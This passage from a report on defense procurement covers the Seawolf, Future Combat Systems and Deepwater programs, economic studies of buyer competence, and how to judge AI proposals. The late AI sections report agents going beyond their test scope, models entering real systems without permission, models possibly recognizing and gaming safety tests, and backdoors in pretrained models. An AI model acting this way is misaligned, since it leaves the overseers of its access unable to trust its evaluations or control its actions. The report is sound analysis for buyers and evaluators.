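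The doors also do not explain the Seawolf's delays. In August 1991 the Navy announced that it had found massive weld failures in the hull, which would delay the submarine until at least 1996, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Seawolf Program Costs and Schedules*. The case of the doors is evidence of a danger the Navy narrowly avoided, not of a large financial loss.

### When a contractor runs the program

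In the early 2000s the Army and the Coast Guard went further and hired companies, called lead systems integrators, to run entire large acquisition programs. These companies made or shared decisions that the government would otherwise make itself. Supporters argued that very complex programs needed such a company, and that it could improve technical oversight and encourage innovation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2009).

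The Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the largest example. The Army planned to replace most of its combat systems with a family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and other equipment, all connected by a new information network. The 14 main systems had to be developed at the same time, in about five and a half years, faster than the Army usually developed a single weapon. FCS needed an estimated 63 million lines of code, more than three times as many as the Joint Strike Fighter. Because software would control about 95 percent of its performance, FCS is a closer parallel to a military AI purchase than the Seawolf is.

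In May 2003 the Army hired Boeing as the integrator, and Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to help. Army leaders had concluded that their own staff could not manage FCS. GAO reported that the Army lacked skills in software and networks and did not have enough people for several separate program offices. Its staff were also divided among branches such as infantry, armor and aviation, which had little experience of developing equipment together. This is unusually direct evidence that a shortage of expertise shaped a purchase, because the buyers gave it as a reason.

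The shortage was visible in the teams that the Army and the integrator used to manage the work jointly. On the network team, the integrator had 28 representatives for every one from the Army. On the team for crewed vehicles, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was about 15 to one. The Army's count included support contractors, so the government's own share was even smaller. A developer normally has more engineers on a project than its customer, so the ratios do not prove that the Army lacked the expertise it needed. But the Army was more heavily outnumbered on the network team, which matches what its leaders said about where their skills were weakest.

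The integrator also helped judge its own work. Boeing was developing the operating software that every other part of FCS had to work with, and it awarded a separate Boeing unit the contract for the software that would present information to soldiers. A later contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further FCS work. The integrator helped turn the Army's broad needs into detailed requirements and jointly led the organization that tested prototypes, and some Army testers worried that they could no longer test independently. It was also responsible for planning future improvements, and GAO thought this could make the integrator indispensable.

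The Pentagon disagreed with parts of this description. It considered the relationship typical of a large development contract and thought GAO had confused the Army's operational requirements with design specifications. GAO clarified its wording but still held that the integrator had an unusually large role. The arrangement also had advantages for the Army, which traditionally had little influence over a prime contractor's supply chain. The Army could veto the integrator's choice of major suppliers and make sure that different vehicles used the same engines and sensors.

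The Army paid about 25 percent more for an average full-time member of the integrator's staff than for a federal employee in the senior executive service. Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of its $2.3 billion fee by a design review planned for 2011, before the main demonstrations of the equipment. The contract required Boeing only to make its best efforts. That is normal for research and development, but the customer then needs engineers who can judge the quality of the work.

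The expected cost of FCS roughly doubled in constant dollars, if the Pentagon's independent cost analysts were right. In 2003 dollars, it rose from $77.2 billion to between $150.5 billion and $162.7 billion. GAO compared the program's estimates in March 2007. Without the adjustment to 2003 dollars, the original estimate was $91.4 billion, which the Army had since raised to $163.7 billion, according to Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007). The independent analysts estimated $203 billion to $234 billion. Critics often say that the cost rose from $92 billion to $234 billion, but these figures are not fully comparable because the second is the top of the independent analysts' range.

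In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed restructuring FCS to lower its risk and meet more immediate needs, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). He planned to break it into smaller programs.

The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had a similar experience with Deepwater, a $24 billion program to modernize its fleet. Six years after the program began, GAO found "cost breaches, schedule slips, and assets designed and delivered with significant defects". Eight patrol boats failed seaworthiness tests. The Coast Guard's commandant acknowledged that the service had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work. His statement is somewhat more credible because he was criticizing his own organization, but it does not show which defects a larger government engineering staff would have caught.

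Congress responded by barring new lead systems integrators after October 2010. The ban removed one way of coping with a shortage of engineers but did not add any engineers. GAO had seen a proposal to use an integrator as a warning that the government might be attempting more than it could manage, though it did not object to integrators in principle. It suggested that the Pentagon consider smaller programs, a more capable workforce or both.

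### Other explanations for the same failures

FCS might have failed no matter how many engineers the Army had employed. All 49 of its critical technologies were immature when the Pentagon approved development in 2003, although the Department's policy called for mature ones. Three years later, the program still lacked firm requirements, mature technologies, a realistic cost estimate and sufficient funding, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). GAO similarly criticized the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship, which critics also count among the integrator programs, for lacking a workable business case and a realistic cost estimate. The cost of its two lead ships more than doubled.

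A stronger engineering staff might have persuaded the Army not to start FCS on such terms. But the Pentagon's leaders already had good reasons for caution. They approved the program against their own policy, planned another review for 18 months later and never held it. In 2006 their cost analysts produced an estimate 24 to 43 percent higher than the Army's, and the leaders did not adopt it, even though GAO noted that such independent estimates had usually been more accurate. More staff would not necessarily have solved this problem, or the one in the Seawolf case, where nobody asked the experts.

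The Army also kept changing what it wanted. In 2004 it increased the requirements and restored systems it had earlier deferred. General Thompson, who answered a later GAO report for the Army, put the overrun at roughly $10 billion, about half of GAO's figure and about 6.5 percent of a $159 billion program. In DefenceTalk, he attributed the increase to four restructurings, larger quantities, inflation and added capabilities. Thompson was defending his own service's program, and GAO thought some of the earlier scope changes had corrected flaws in the original plan. Good engineers can help prevent such flaws, but they cannot stop a service from deciding to buy more.

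Programs that the government ran itself have also failed. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried into the Second World War. Development began in 1922, but the torpedo was not fully effective until the late summer of 1943, more than a year and a half after Pearl Harbor. Newport had become the Navy's only organization for developing and producing torpedoes, so the Navy had no competing group of engineers to challenge its work.

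FCS had a smaller failure of this kind when a lightweight armor that the Army was developing outside Boeing's contract did not perform as well as expected. Partly for that reason, the Army raised the weight limit for its vehicles from 24 to 29 tons, so they needed a larger transport aircraft. Government engineers may be as hopeful about a product they develop as a contractor would be, so they are more useful for judging products that others develop.

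The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Britain. In 2011 RAND, a non-profit research organization, drew lessons from five submarine programs in the United States, Britain and Australia. Britain's Ministry of Defence had kept a large technical staff to oversee submarine design until it began the Astute program. It then cut or abolished many of these organizations and transferred their responsibilities to industry, under an approach known as "eyes on, hands off". As a result, the ministry could not see the contractor's problems with designing and building the submarines. It later began to rebuild the staff it had lost. RAND's most important strategic lesson was that a government must be an informed partner.

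However, Britain changed several other things at about the same time. The contractor took over responsibility for every phase of the design, a responsibility the government had previously shared. There had been a long gap since the previous class of submarine, and the shipyard changed owners twice during the program. RAND's researchers also considered stable funding, requirements and management necessary for success, and warned that it was hard to trace a result to any one decision. All five programs had cost and schedule problems early on. The American Virginia class, which later gained a good reputation, had them even though the US Navy usually brought considerable technical knowledge to its submarine programs.

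The cases people write about are also a biased sample. Investigators examined the Seawolf's doors, FCS and Deepwater because something had gone wrong. If a Navy engineer rejects a bad alloy at the design stage, there is no accident or overrun to investigate, and a thinly staffed office that buys well attracts little attention. The cases are good evidence that a buyer's ignorance can cause a specific error, as it apparently did with the doors, but they cannot show how often that happens, or how much of the extra cost of a program like FCS the Army would have avoided with more engineers of its own.

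## Do more capable government buyers get measurably better results?

Economists have studied this question by comparing thousands of ordinary contracts. The comparison is fairly simple for standard goods, because many public offices buy the same item at different prices. In 2009 Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that Italian public buyers would save 21 percent if they all paid as little as the buyers near the bottom of the price range. They attributed 83 percent of the waste to inefficiency and the rest to corruption.

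Research, construction and complex services have no standard price, so economists have used delays, cost overruns and patents to measure success in four studies of US federal spending. All four found that the government's own staff affect these outcomes, though the studies measured different aspects of staffing.

### Why a capable office can look like a bad one

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) combines records of federal service and construction contracts from 2010 to 2015 with a yearly survey of government employees, covering 96 bureaus in 23 agencies. It measures a bureau's competence by one survey question, which asked employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work.

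In a simple comparison, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, but their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest ratings. The researchers attributed this to capable agencies handling more complex contracts, which are more likely to go wrong whoever manages them.

To get around this problem, the researchers needed an event that changed a bureau's competence but was unrelated to the difficulty of its purchases. Economists call such an event an instrument. The researchers used the deaths of managers and other office staff who were relatively young and well paid. Suppose two offices buy similar building repairs, and one of them loses a 42-year-old manager to a heart attack. The contracts did not cause the death, and nobody could have planned for it. If that office's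 competence rating then falls by two points and its repairs take ten days longer than the other office's, each lost point adds about five days. The researchers did a more elaborate version of this calculation across all the bureaus.

The method works only if a death affects contracts solely through competence. Grief, for example, might also slow an office down. The researchers argued that the condition holds because they defined competence broadly, to include good management as well as skill. With that definition, however, the main result cannot show how much skill alone matters.

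They found that an increase of one standard deviation in competence, enough to lift an average bureau above roughly five-sixths of the others, cut delays by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent, and the number of renegotiations by about half. The version published in a journal, *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (2020), also reports significant reductions in all three.

These effects were about ten times as large as those from the plain comparison, possibly because capable bureaus get much harder work, which would hide most of their advantage in that comparison. But the estimate would be too high if deaths delayed contracts in ways unrelated to competence.

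The researchers calculated that if every bureau became as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which stood at about the top tenth, cost overruns would fall by $14.7 billion over the whole period and delays by 4.8 million days. An earlier version, which they summarized for the economics website VoxEU, gave figures of $13.5 billion and 7.2 million days. These totals are only rough, since the estimated time savings fell by a third between versions, although the savings in money hardly changed.

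Another weakness of the competence rating is that many of the people who gave it probably had nothing to do with buying. The survey went to about half of the employees at the participating agencies, and on average 47 percent of them replied. Respondents rated their own unit, so the rating is closer to a general opinion of how well the bureau works than to a test of whether its engineers can judge a proposal.

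### Patents from military research

Patents are a better measure of a research contract than delays and overruns, since nobody knows in advance how long a discovery will take. A firm that invents something under a federal contract must disclose it, and any resulting patent must name the contract, so economists can match the patent to the office that bought the research.

*Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,750 research contracts that federal offices awarded between 2006 and 2012. The Defense Department awarded about 85 percent of them, and NASA awarded most of the rest. The contracts were worth $10.8 billion in total, but half started at less than $245,000. Most produced no patent, and all 1,750 together produced 221.

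The researchers again looked at deaths among relatively young, well-paid staff, whom they took to be mostly managers. They reported that a 1 percent increase in such deaths during the six months before an award reduced patents per contract by 32.3 percent. Citations to the patents, a common sign of their importance, fell by 20.5 percent.

The effect is less dramatic than it sounds, because "1 percent" here means one percentage point of an office's relevant staff, and deaths rarely removed that many. On average, 0.01 percent of them died in a six-month period, and the share was about 0.2 percent or lower in 99 percent of cases. The median office had 445 such employees. At the estimated rate, one death there would mean about 8 percent fewer patents, which is still a lot for the loss of one person.

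The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. Most contracts had no patents, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every patent count before taking logarithms. Their choice of constant changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

The timing of a death also mattered. Deaths in the six months after an award had no significant effect on the number of patents, although citations fell. The researchers concluded that buyers matter most when they are defining the work and choosing a firm, before the contract begins. However, their data did not show which employees had worked on which contract, so an office that had just lost a manager may have examined all its pending contracts less carefully.

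Giuffrida and Raiteri (2023), in *Bureaucratic Frictions and Innovation Procurement*, studied contracting officers' workload using 1,970 research contracts that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded from 2005 to 2012. They counted the officers buying research in each office each year and held the office's budget and number of purchases constant, so more officers meant less work for each.

The study could not just compare busy offices with quiet ones, because managers hire extra staff when they expect difficult contracts. It used retirement as an instrument instead. Managers know who is eligible to retire and hire replacements in advance. When eligible employees stay on, often for personal reasons such as their health or a spouse's plans, the office has more people than its manager expected.

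Giuffrida and Raiteri found that one additional contracting officer, an increase of about 3 percent for the average office, raised the chance that a contract would lead to a patent by 2.5 percentage points, or 28 percent of the average rate of about 9 percent. They compared contracts by the same officer in busier and quieter years, so differences in talent between officers do not explain the result. When officers had less work, their contractors were also more likely to win a follow-on research contract without competition, which is another measure of success.

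A 28 percent gain from a 3 percent larger staff is surprisingly big, more than ten times the estimate from a simple correlation. It would be risky to assume that the next ten officers would each add as much. The employees who postpone retirement have long experience, so part of the benefit may come from their knowledge and not only from the larger staff.

The likely explanation is that overloaded officers give firms poorer guidance. They allowed companies less time to submit proposals, and their workload hurt small and inexperienced contractors but had no effect on the patents of large, experienced firms. In an earlier draft, *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (2022), Giuffrida and Raiteri described the contracting officer as working closely with the laboratory's scientists to turn an abstract idea into clear contract terms. That takes time even when the scientists are very good,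 so a laboratory could keep all its researchers and still buy badly if it had too few officials to write the contracts.

### When government scientists share control of a project

Government experts can also take part in the research after the award. Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2018), in *Public Contracting for Private Innovation*, examined whether this helps by comparing 3,158 grants with 916 cooperative agreements that federal agencies made with businesses between 2000 and 2011. They left out ordinary procurement contracts, as well as the Defense Department because of gaps in the data.

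A firm with a grant makes nearly all the decisions and sends in a progress report, often only once a year. Under a cooperative agreement, government scientists share the decisions, sometimes daily, and can often end a project that is going badly. When the National Cancer Institute and the company GlobeImmune worked on a yeast-based cancer treatment, for example, each appointed a principal investigator.

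About 33 percent of the cooperative agreements led to a patent, compared with 7 percent of the grants. But the two groups were very different. Large firms received three-quarters of the cooperative agreements and only 13 percent of the grants. After adjusting for such differences, Bruce and colleagues estimated that the cooperative agreements were 28 percentage points more likely to produce a patent than they would have been as grants, while closer government control would have added only about 8 points for the projects that actually received grants.

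The researchers also checked whether the government had people who understood the work. They matched words in each project's description to job titles in 59 groups of federal occupations, then looked for sponsoring-bureau employees in the matching groups within 100 miles of the research site. An official can make that round trip in a day with time for a half-day meeting. Bureaus with all the relevant occupations nearby were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a cooperative agreement. Agencies also used these agreements more for early-stage research, where it is harder to tell bad luck from lack of effort.

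In the published version, *Public contracting for private innovation* (2019), Bruce and colleagues advised officials to use cooperative agreements for early, uncertain projects, "but only when government scientists with relevant expertise are located near" the firm. If they are right, this is good evidence for the smart-buyer idea, because it means that government control over a project does not help without relevant expertise.

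But the evidence for "only" is indirect. The researchers used nearby expertise as an instrumental variable to predict which type of agreement a bureau would choose, and they assumed that it had no other influence on patents. Their main analysis did not compare cooperative agreements with and without experts nearby. By their measure, the average cooperative agreement had local staff in only about 12 percent of the relevant occupational groups. The measure is crude because it depends on the wording of short project descriptions, but the low figure suggests that many agreements may have succeeded without much expertise nearby.

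Bruce and colleagues also found that cooperative agreements were less likely to produce patents when each local government researcher had more agreements to look after. This fits the Air Force results on workload, although the overworked people in this study were scientists.

### Skill or cooperation?

None of these results isolates the effect of government engineers' technical knowledge. In their study of competence, Decarolis and colleagues used survey questions about cooperation, incentives and skills to try to find out why some bureaus were better than others. They could not separate the causal effects of these factors, but several pieces of evidence suggested that cooperation within the office mattered most. They concluded that certifying individual contracting officers was useful but might not be enough, and that certification should also cover how an office organizes its purchasing.

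This complicates the argument that the Pentagon mainly needs more experts. It also fits what happened with the Seawolf's torpedo doors, where the Navy had the right metallurgists but the program office apparently did not consult them.

The results were more mixed in the study of military research contracts. Offices whose staff reported better cooperation produced more patents, but employees' ratings of skills and incentives were not clearly related to patent output. Cooperative offices also suffered just as much as others when a manager died. Decarolis and colleagues took this as a sign that good teamwork could not replace lost specialized knowledge.

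They found another sign of this in differences between the services. Deaths reduced patents in the Army and the Air Force but not in the Navy. According to earlier research they cite, the Army and the Air Force used project managers with technical knowledge, while the Navy bought through regional offices whose contracting officers mostly lacked it. The Army and the Air Force also got 0.16 patents per project, compared with 0.08 for the Navy. The services buy different kinds of research, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is the closest any of the four studies comes to a direct test of technical skill among military buyers.

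The weak results for skill may reflect how the surveys measured it more than how much it matters. Staff who do not know what their office is missing can rate it highly, while employees notice quickly when colleagues do not cooperate. These ratings therefore do not show that knowledge is unimportant. Cooperation helps a buyer largely because it brings in people who know something the buyer does not.

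More recent evidence from outside defense supports the importance of qualified staff. *The effects of digitalization on the functioning of the public sector* (Frigo and Mocetti, 2025), a Bank of Italy study, examines what happened when Italian public bodies moved their purchasing online. The benefits were greatest for competitive tenders, in local authorities that had been less transparent, and in those with better qualified staff. New purchasing technology thus seems to help skilled offices most, which is a reason to doubt that it can make up for a lack of skill.

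### How far the results apply to military AI

A patent shows that a contract produced something new, but not that the military needed the invention, paid a fair price for it or could use it in combat. Some of the contracts in the 2021 study led to patents behind voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners, which helped the economy but not obviously the armed forces. Giuffrida and Raiteri defend the measure by citing earlier research showing that most of the Pentagon's research offices use patents to judge their own early-stage projects. Secrecy could keep some military inventions out of the patent data, but the Patent Office imposed only about 105 new secrecy orders a year between 2006 and 2012.

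The competence study may understate the value of technical expertise in weapons programs, where catching a defect matters more than finishing on time. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and insists on a redesign delays the contract, raises its cost and probably adds a renegotiation, all of which count as worse results in the study.

The four studies are also not fully independent. Giuffrida worked on three of them, and three rely on patents. The two that deal mainly with military research use the same patent database and cover Air Force contracts from almost the same years, so they probably include some of the same contracts. The studies' agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate research teams using different data.

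None of the studies covers AI purchases, and the most recent contracts they cover date from 2015, before the present AI market existed. The 2021 study sorted a wider set of 3,430 research contracts by subject, and only 16 were in mathematics and computer science, although other categories probably included some software. Most of the evidence concerns government-commissioned research, whereas a Pentagon office that buys AI today may be choosing a finished commercial product. In that case, it has less chance to guide the company's work and more need to judge what the company has already built.

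The effect for AI is even harder to predict because the results differed by type of firm. Overwork among Air Force officers did no measurable harm to the inventions of large, experienced contractors. If the same is true of the big AI companies, a shortage of government staff may not make them less inventive. But a very inventive company can still sell the Pentagon a system that does not suit its needs, and patent counts would not show this.

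## What must a buyer know to judge an AI proposal?

A finished AI product is harder to judge than most equipment. An engineer buying a truck can estimate the load it will carry from its axles, springs and engine, then confirm the estimate with a few trials. Developers build an image detector by giving it labeled examples and running a training program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels. No one can tell by reading those numbers which new images the detector will get wrong.

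The buyer therefore depends on tests, but no test can cover every image the detector might process. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists this problem among eight ways in which AI differs from conventional software for a defense buyer.

### What a 95 percent score means

Suppose a vendor offers the Army a detector for drone images. It catches 95 percent of the images that contain a target and wrongly flags 5 percent of the images that do not. In the field, most images contain nothing of interest. If 100 out of 100,000 contain a target, the results look like this:

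| | Target present | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or 1.9 percent, are right. The vendor has not lied. If half of the images in its own test contained a target, 95 percent of the alerts in that test were right. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of images that contain a target. For half of the alerts in the field to be right, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

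Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector classifies 95 percent of the images correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent of them correctly.

The detector may still be worth buying. Without it, analysts who spend ten seconds on each image need about 278 hours to look at all 100,000. With it, they need about 14 hours to check the alerts, and they miss five targets. That could be a very good trade for analysts, but a weapon that fired on every alert would be wrong 98 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to know what happens after an alert before deciding whether the score is good enough.

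The vendor also had some control over the 95 and 5 percent figures. Most detectors score each image by how likely it is to contain a target, and the developer sets the threshold above which the software raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Two companies that report results at different thresholds may have equally good detectors, so an evaluator asks each for results across the full range of thresholds. The results also depend on what counts as a detection. A company might count a vehicle as found if the software flagged it in one frame out of 300, even if that alert came too late for an analyst watching live video.

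Error rates can hide which mistakes the software makes. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, describe a hypothetical system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It has the same error rate for black and white people, but when it is wrong, it labels black people as high risk and white people as low risk. A military detector could be equally accurate in deserts and towns, yet miss vehicles in deserts and raise false alarms over civilian traffic in towns.

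### How many trials are enough?

The vendor's 95 percent figure is an estimate. If the detector caught 95 of 100 target images in the company's test, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. If the detector caught 19 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 75 percent.

Reliability claims need more trials than most people expect. Suppose the Army runs 100 trials of the whole system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 percent, the chance of 100 clean trials would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or 4.8 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, but no stronger claim.

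If p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, which is about 3/n. To support a failure rate below 0.1 percent, the Army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one flight show the same few vehicles in the same light, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate trials. The number of trials needed also grows quickly when performance depends on conditions. Four altitudes, four kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain make 64 combinations, and 100 target images for each would total 6,400. Few programs can afford that many, so someone has to decide which combinations matter most in combat.

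### Test images and field images

A large test is of little use if its images differ from the ones the Army will collect. A vendor may show that its test covered deserts, forests and snow without mentioning that all the pictures were taken at noon with one type of camera. Zick and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. A vendor selling software to prioritize people for vaccination might list the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. An official could compare that list with the local population and be satisfied, but an expert would also ask how many of the patients had weak immune systems or worked in front-line jobs.

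Location alone can affect an AI system's accuracy. Emergency management officials told GAO they expected accuracy problems when software for assessing disaster damage was used on images from regions outside its training data.

The evaluator also has to ask who decided which test images contained a target. If the people labeling the images overlooked camouflaged vehicles, the detector gets credit for overlooking them too. The most reliable labels come from exercises in which the testers placed the vehicles themselves and so know where each one was.

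Even a realistic test can give a false result if some of its examples were also in the training data, because the score then partly reflects memory. This problem, called data leakage, often happens by accident. A developer with 50 drone videos might mix all the frames together and choose a tenth of them at random for testing. Nearly every test frame then has an almost identical neighbor in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier. Setting aside whole flights for testing, preferably over different places, avoids the problem.

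Leakage can also happen when a company tests repeatedly on the same images. If it tries 40 versions of its detector and reports the best score, it has partly fitted the product to the test. The buyer's best protection is a set of images that the vendor has never seen, as White House guidance on AI purchases recommends. The Army would have to collect and label those images, keep them secret and replace them from time to time, since each round of testing gives vendors some information about them.

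### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

A test score is an average over the conditions in the test, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the detector does worst. If the detector misses 5 percent of vehicles because they are under a certain kind of netting, the enemy can put that netting on every vehicle, and the failure rate could approach 100 percent. Decoys can also flood analysts with false alarms. Testing on more random images will not measure these weaknesses, so the Army needs people who try to defeat the detector and have enough time and access to do it properly.

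Some weaknesses may be in the product before it reaches the field. Developers often start from a model that somebody else trained, and Lugo and Davis warn that such a model can bring hidden backdoors or the effects of deliberately corrupted training data into military equipment. A backdoor makes the software misbehave when a particular trigger appears, such as a certain pattern painted on a roof. Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it because they don't include the trigger. An evaluator therefore has to trace where the model and its data came from.

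Conditions can also change without any deception. Zick and colleagues wrote in 2024 that machine learning systems tended to perform poorly on data very different from their training data. Newer models trained on a wider range of images probably cope better, but the buyer still has to test that. It also helps to know whether the detector flags images unlike those in its training data or just returns a confident answer.

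### Drift and new versions

Drift can occur even when nobody has changed the software. For example, the Army might fit a new camera to its drones, or move them from a dry region to a snowy one. Zick and colleagues give the example of a tumor detector that begins to receive scans from younger patients after doctors lower the recommended age for cancer screening. Those scans may look different from the ones in its training data. Using the software can also cause drift, because an enemy that has lost vehicles to a detector will hide the next ones differently.

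Drift is difficult to notice when targets are rare. Suppose the next 100,000 images contain 100 targets, and the detector's catch rate falls from 95 to 80 percent. It now misses 20 targets instead of five, scattered among about 95,000 images that no analyst looks at. A random check of 1,000 of those images would probably find no targets at all. Correct alerts would drop from 95 to 80, but they could also drop because the enemy moved some vehicles away. One solution is to park known vehicles under the drone's route every few weeks and count how many the software finds. Somebody has to plan and pay for this before the system enters service. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's main guidance for buying software gave weak directions or none on managing drift and deciding when to retrain a model.

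An update creates a different problem, because nobody has tested the new version in the field. It can perform better on average and still have new faults. Suppose the old version found 9,500 out of 10,000 targets and the new one finds 9,700. The new version might find 400 targets that the old one missed, but miss 200 that the old one found. If most of those 200 are vehicles in snow, the update is worse for a unit in the Arctic. The evaluator should therefore test both versions on the same images and examine each target on which their results differ.

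When the software runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can replace the model without the Army installing anything. A contract can require the vendor to keep a fixed version available and give notice of changes, but the Army then needs staff who can repeat the tests within the notice period.

### Questions for the vendor

An expert evaluator would put questions like these to the company selling the detector:

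- How many test images contained a target, and what were the hits and false alarms for each kind of terrain and weather?
- Which threshold gave the 95 and 5 percent figures, and what are the results at other thresholds?
- Does one "detection" mean an image, a vehicle or a whole pass of the drone?
- Where, when and with which cameras did you collect the test images, and who labeled them?
- Did you separate training and test images by flight and location, or frame by frame?
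- How many versions did you try on these images before reporting this score?
- Who has tried to fool the detector with netting, decoys or partly hidden vehicles, and how often did they succeed?
- Which outside models and datasets did you build on, and how did you check them?
- What would tell the Army that performance had fallen, and how long would retraining take?
- Will you deliver the exact version that earned this score, and will it run on the Army's hardware?
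- May the Army test the product before the award, on images you have not seen?

The hard part of using this list is judging the answers. Zick and colleagues concluded this after examining two checklists for government AI purchases and speaking to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They compared the checklists to the ones pilots use, which remind a trained person what to check but do not teach a passenger to fly. They feared that without experts, many assessments would depend on whether a vendor's answer was plausible rather than whether it was satisfactory.

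A Harvard research group tested this idea by looking for ways to satisfy one of the checklists while defeating its purpose. For example, a vendor could avoid a transparency requirement by claiming that its algorithm was too complex to explain. An official without technical knowledge might accept that claim, but a specialist would know that a simpler model sometimes performs just as well and that researchers can partly explain complex ones. The exercise shows how a vendor could mislead a generalist, but not how often this happens. Zick and colleagues also found that the checklists omitted few subjects, so a generalist who uses one will at least know when to call for help.

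### General-purpose models and agents

The detector is relatively easy to test because it does only one task. A general-purpose model can summarize a report, write code or answer questions about maintenance, and its users will find other uses that the buyer never considered. The buyer has no single stock of examples, like field images for the detector, from which to draw a fair sample. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist. An evaluator has to choose the uses that matter most, write realistic tasks for each and find people who can grade the results. The graders need to know the subject, because a fluent summary of an intelligence report may leave out the one important sentence and other readers won't notice.

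Data leakage is also harder to rule out, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text that may include published test questions and answers. Companies also report scores on tests of whether a model behaves safely, but the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

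Agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake at each step would finish 100 steps without one only 37 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the calculation is a rough guide, but it shows why a test of single answers reveals little about how an agent will perform on a long task. The buyer must also evaluate the agent's permissions, because the same mistake does more damage if the agent can delete files.

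Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test once would have a 79 percent chance of missing this behavior.

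Specialists with far more time and access than a program office struggled in 2026 to measure what such models can do. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities with those tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones. Buyers usually worry that a product can do too little, but a buyer who does not know how much an agent can do cannot easily decide which restrictions it needs.

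In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think the company's evidence came close to ruling out the danger with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

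More access did not settle such questions. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using extensive private data from the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

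A developer can also be wrong about its own product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems without permission during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehavior. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

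Anthropic also recreated part of one incident in a simulation. The model involved took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The company was cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that one version's test results apply to the next. A model may also behave better when its surroundings look like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

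These specialists were mostly asking about rare and extreme behavior, which is much harder to measure than whether a chatbot writes a good summary. A buyer who intends to connect an agent to military networks needs to know about such behavior, even though a buyer of office software often doesn't. The experience of 2026 suggests that hiring experts will reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. An expert may then be most useful for recognizing that the evidence is too weak and advising the Army to limit what the agent can do.

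### Data rights, computing and price

A lawyer drafting a clause that gives the Army rights to "the model" needs an engineer to specify what the Army would need in order to use those rights. To retrain an image detector without the vendor, another company would probably want the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training images and their labels, and the software that prepared the images. If the contract covers only the finished program, the Army may have to go back to the same vendor whenever conditions change.

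The Army's own corrections are also valuable, because each time an analyst marks an alert as false, the Army creates a new labeled example. The vendor could use these examples to improve a product it sells to others, or the Army could give them to a competitor at the next contract. Some officials who run established AI programs told GAO that owning the data should come before acquiring the algorithm. Rights to the software's output can matter just as much. Emergency managers could not share their damage assessments with state and federal partners because they had not obtained those rights in the contract.

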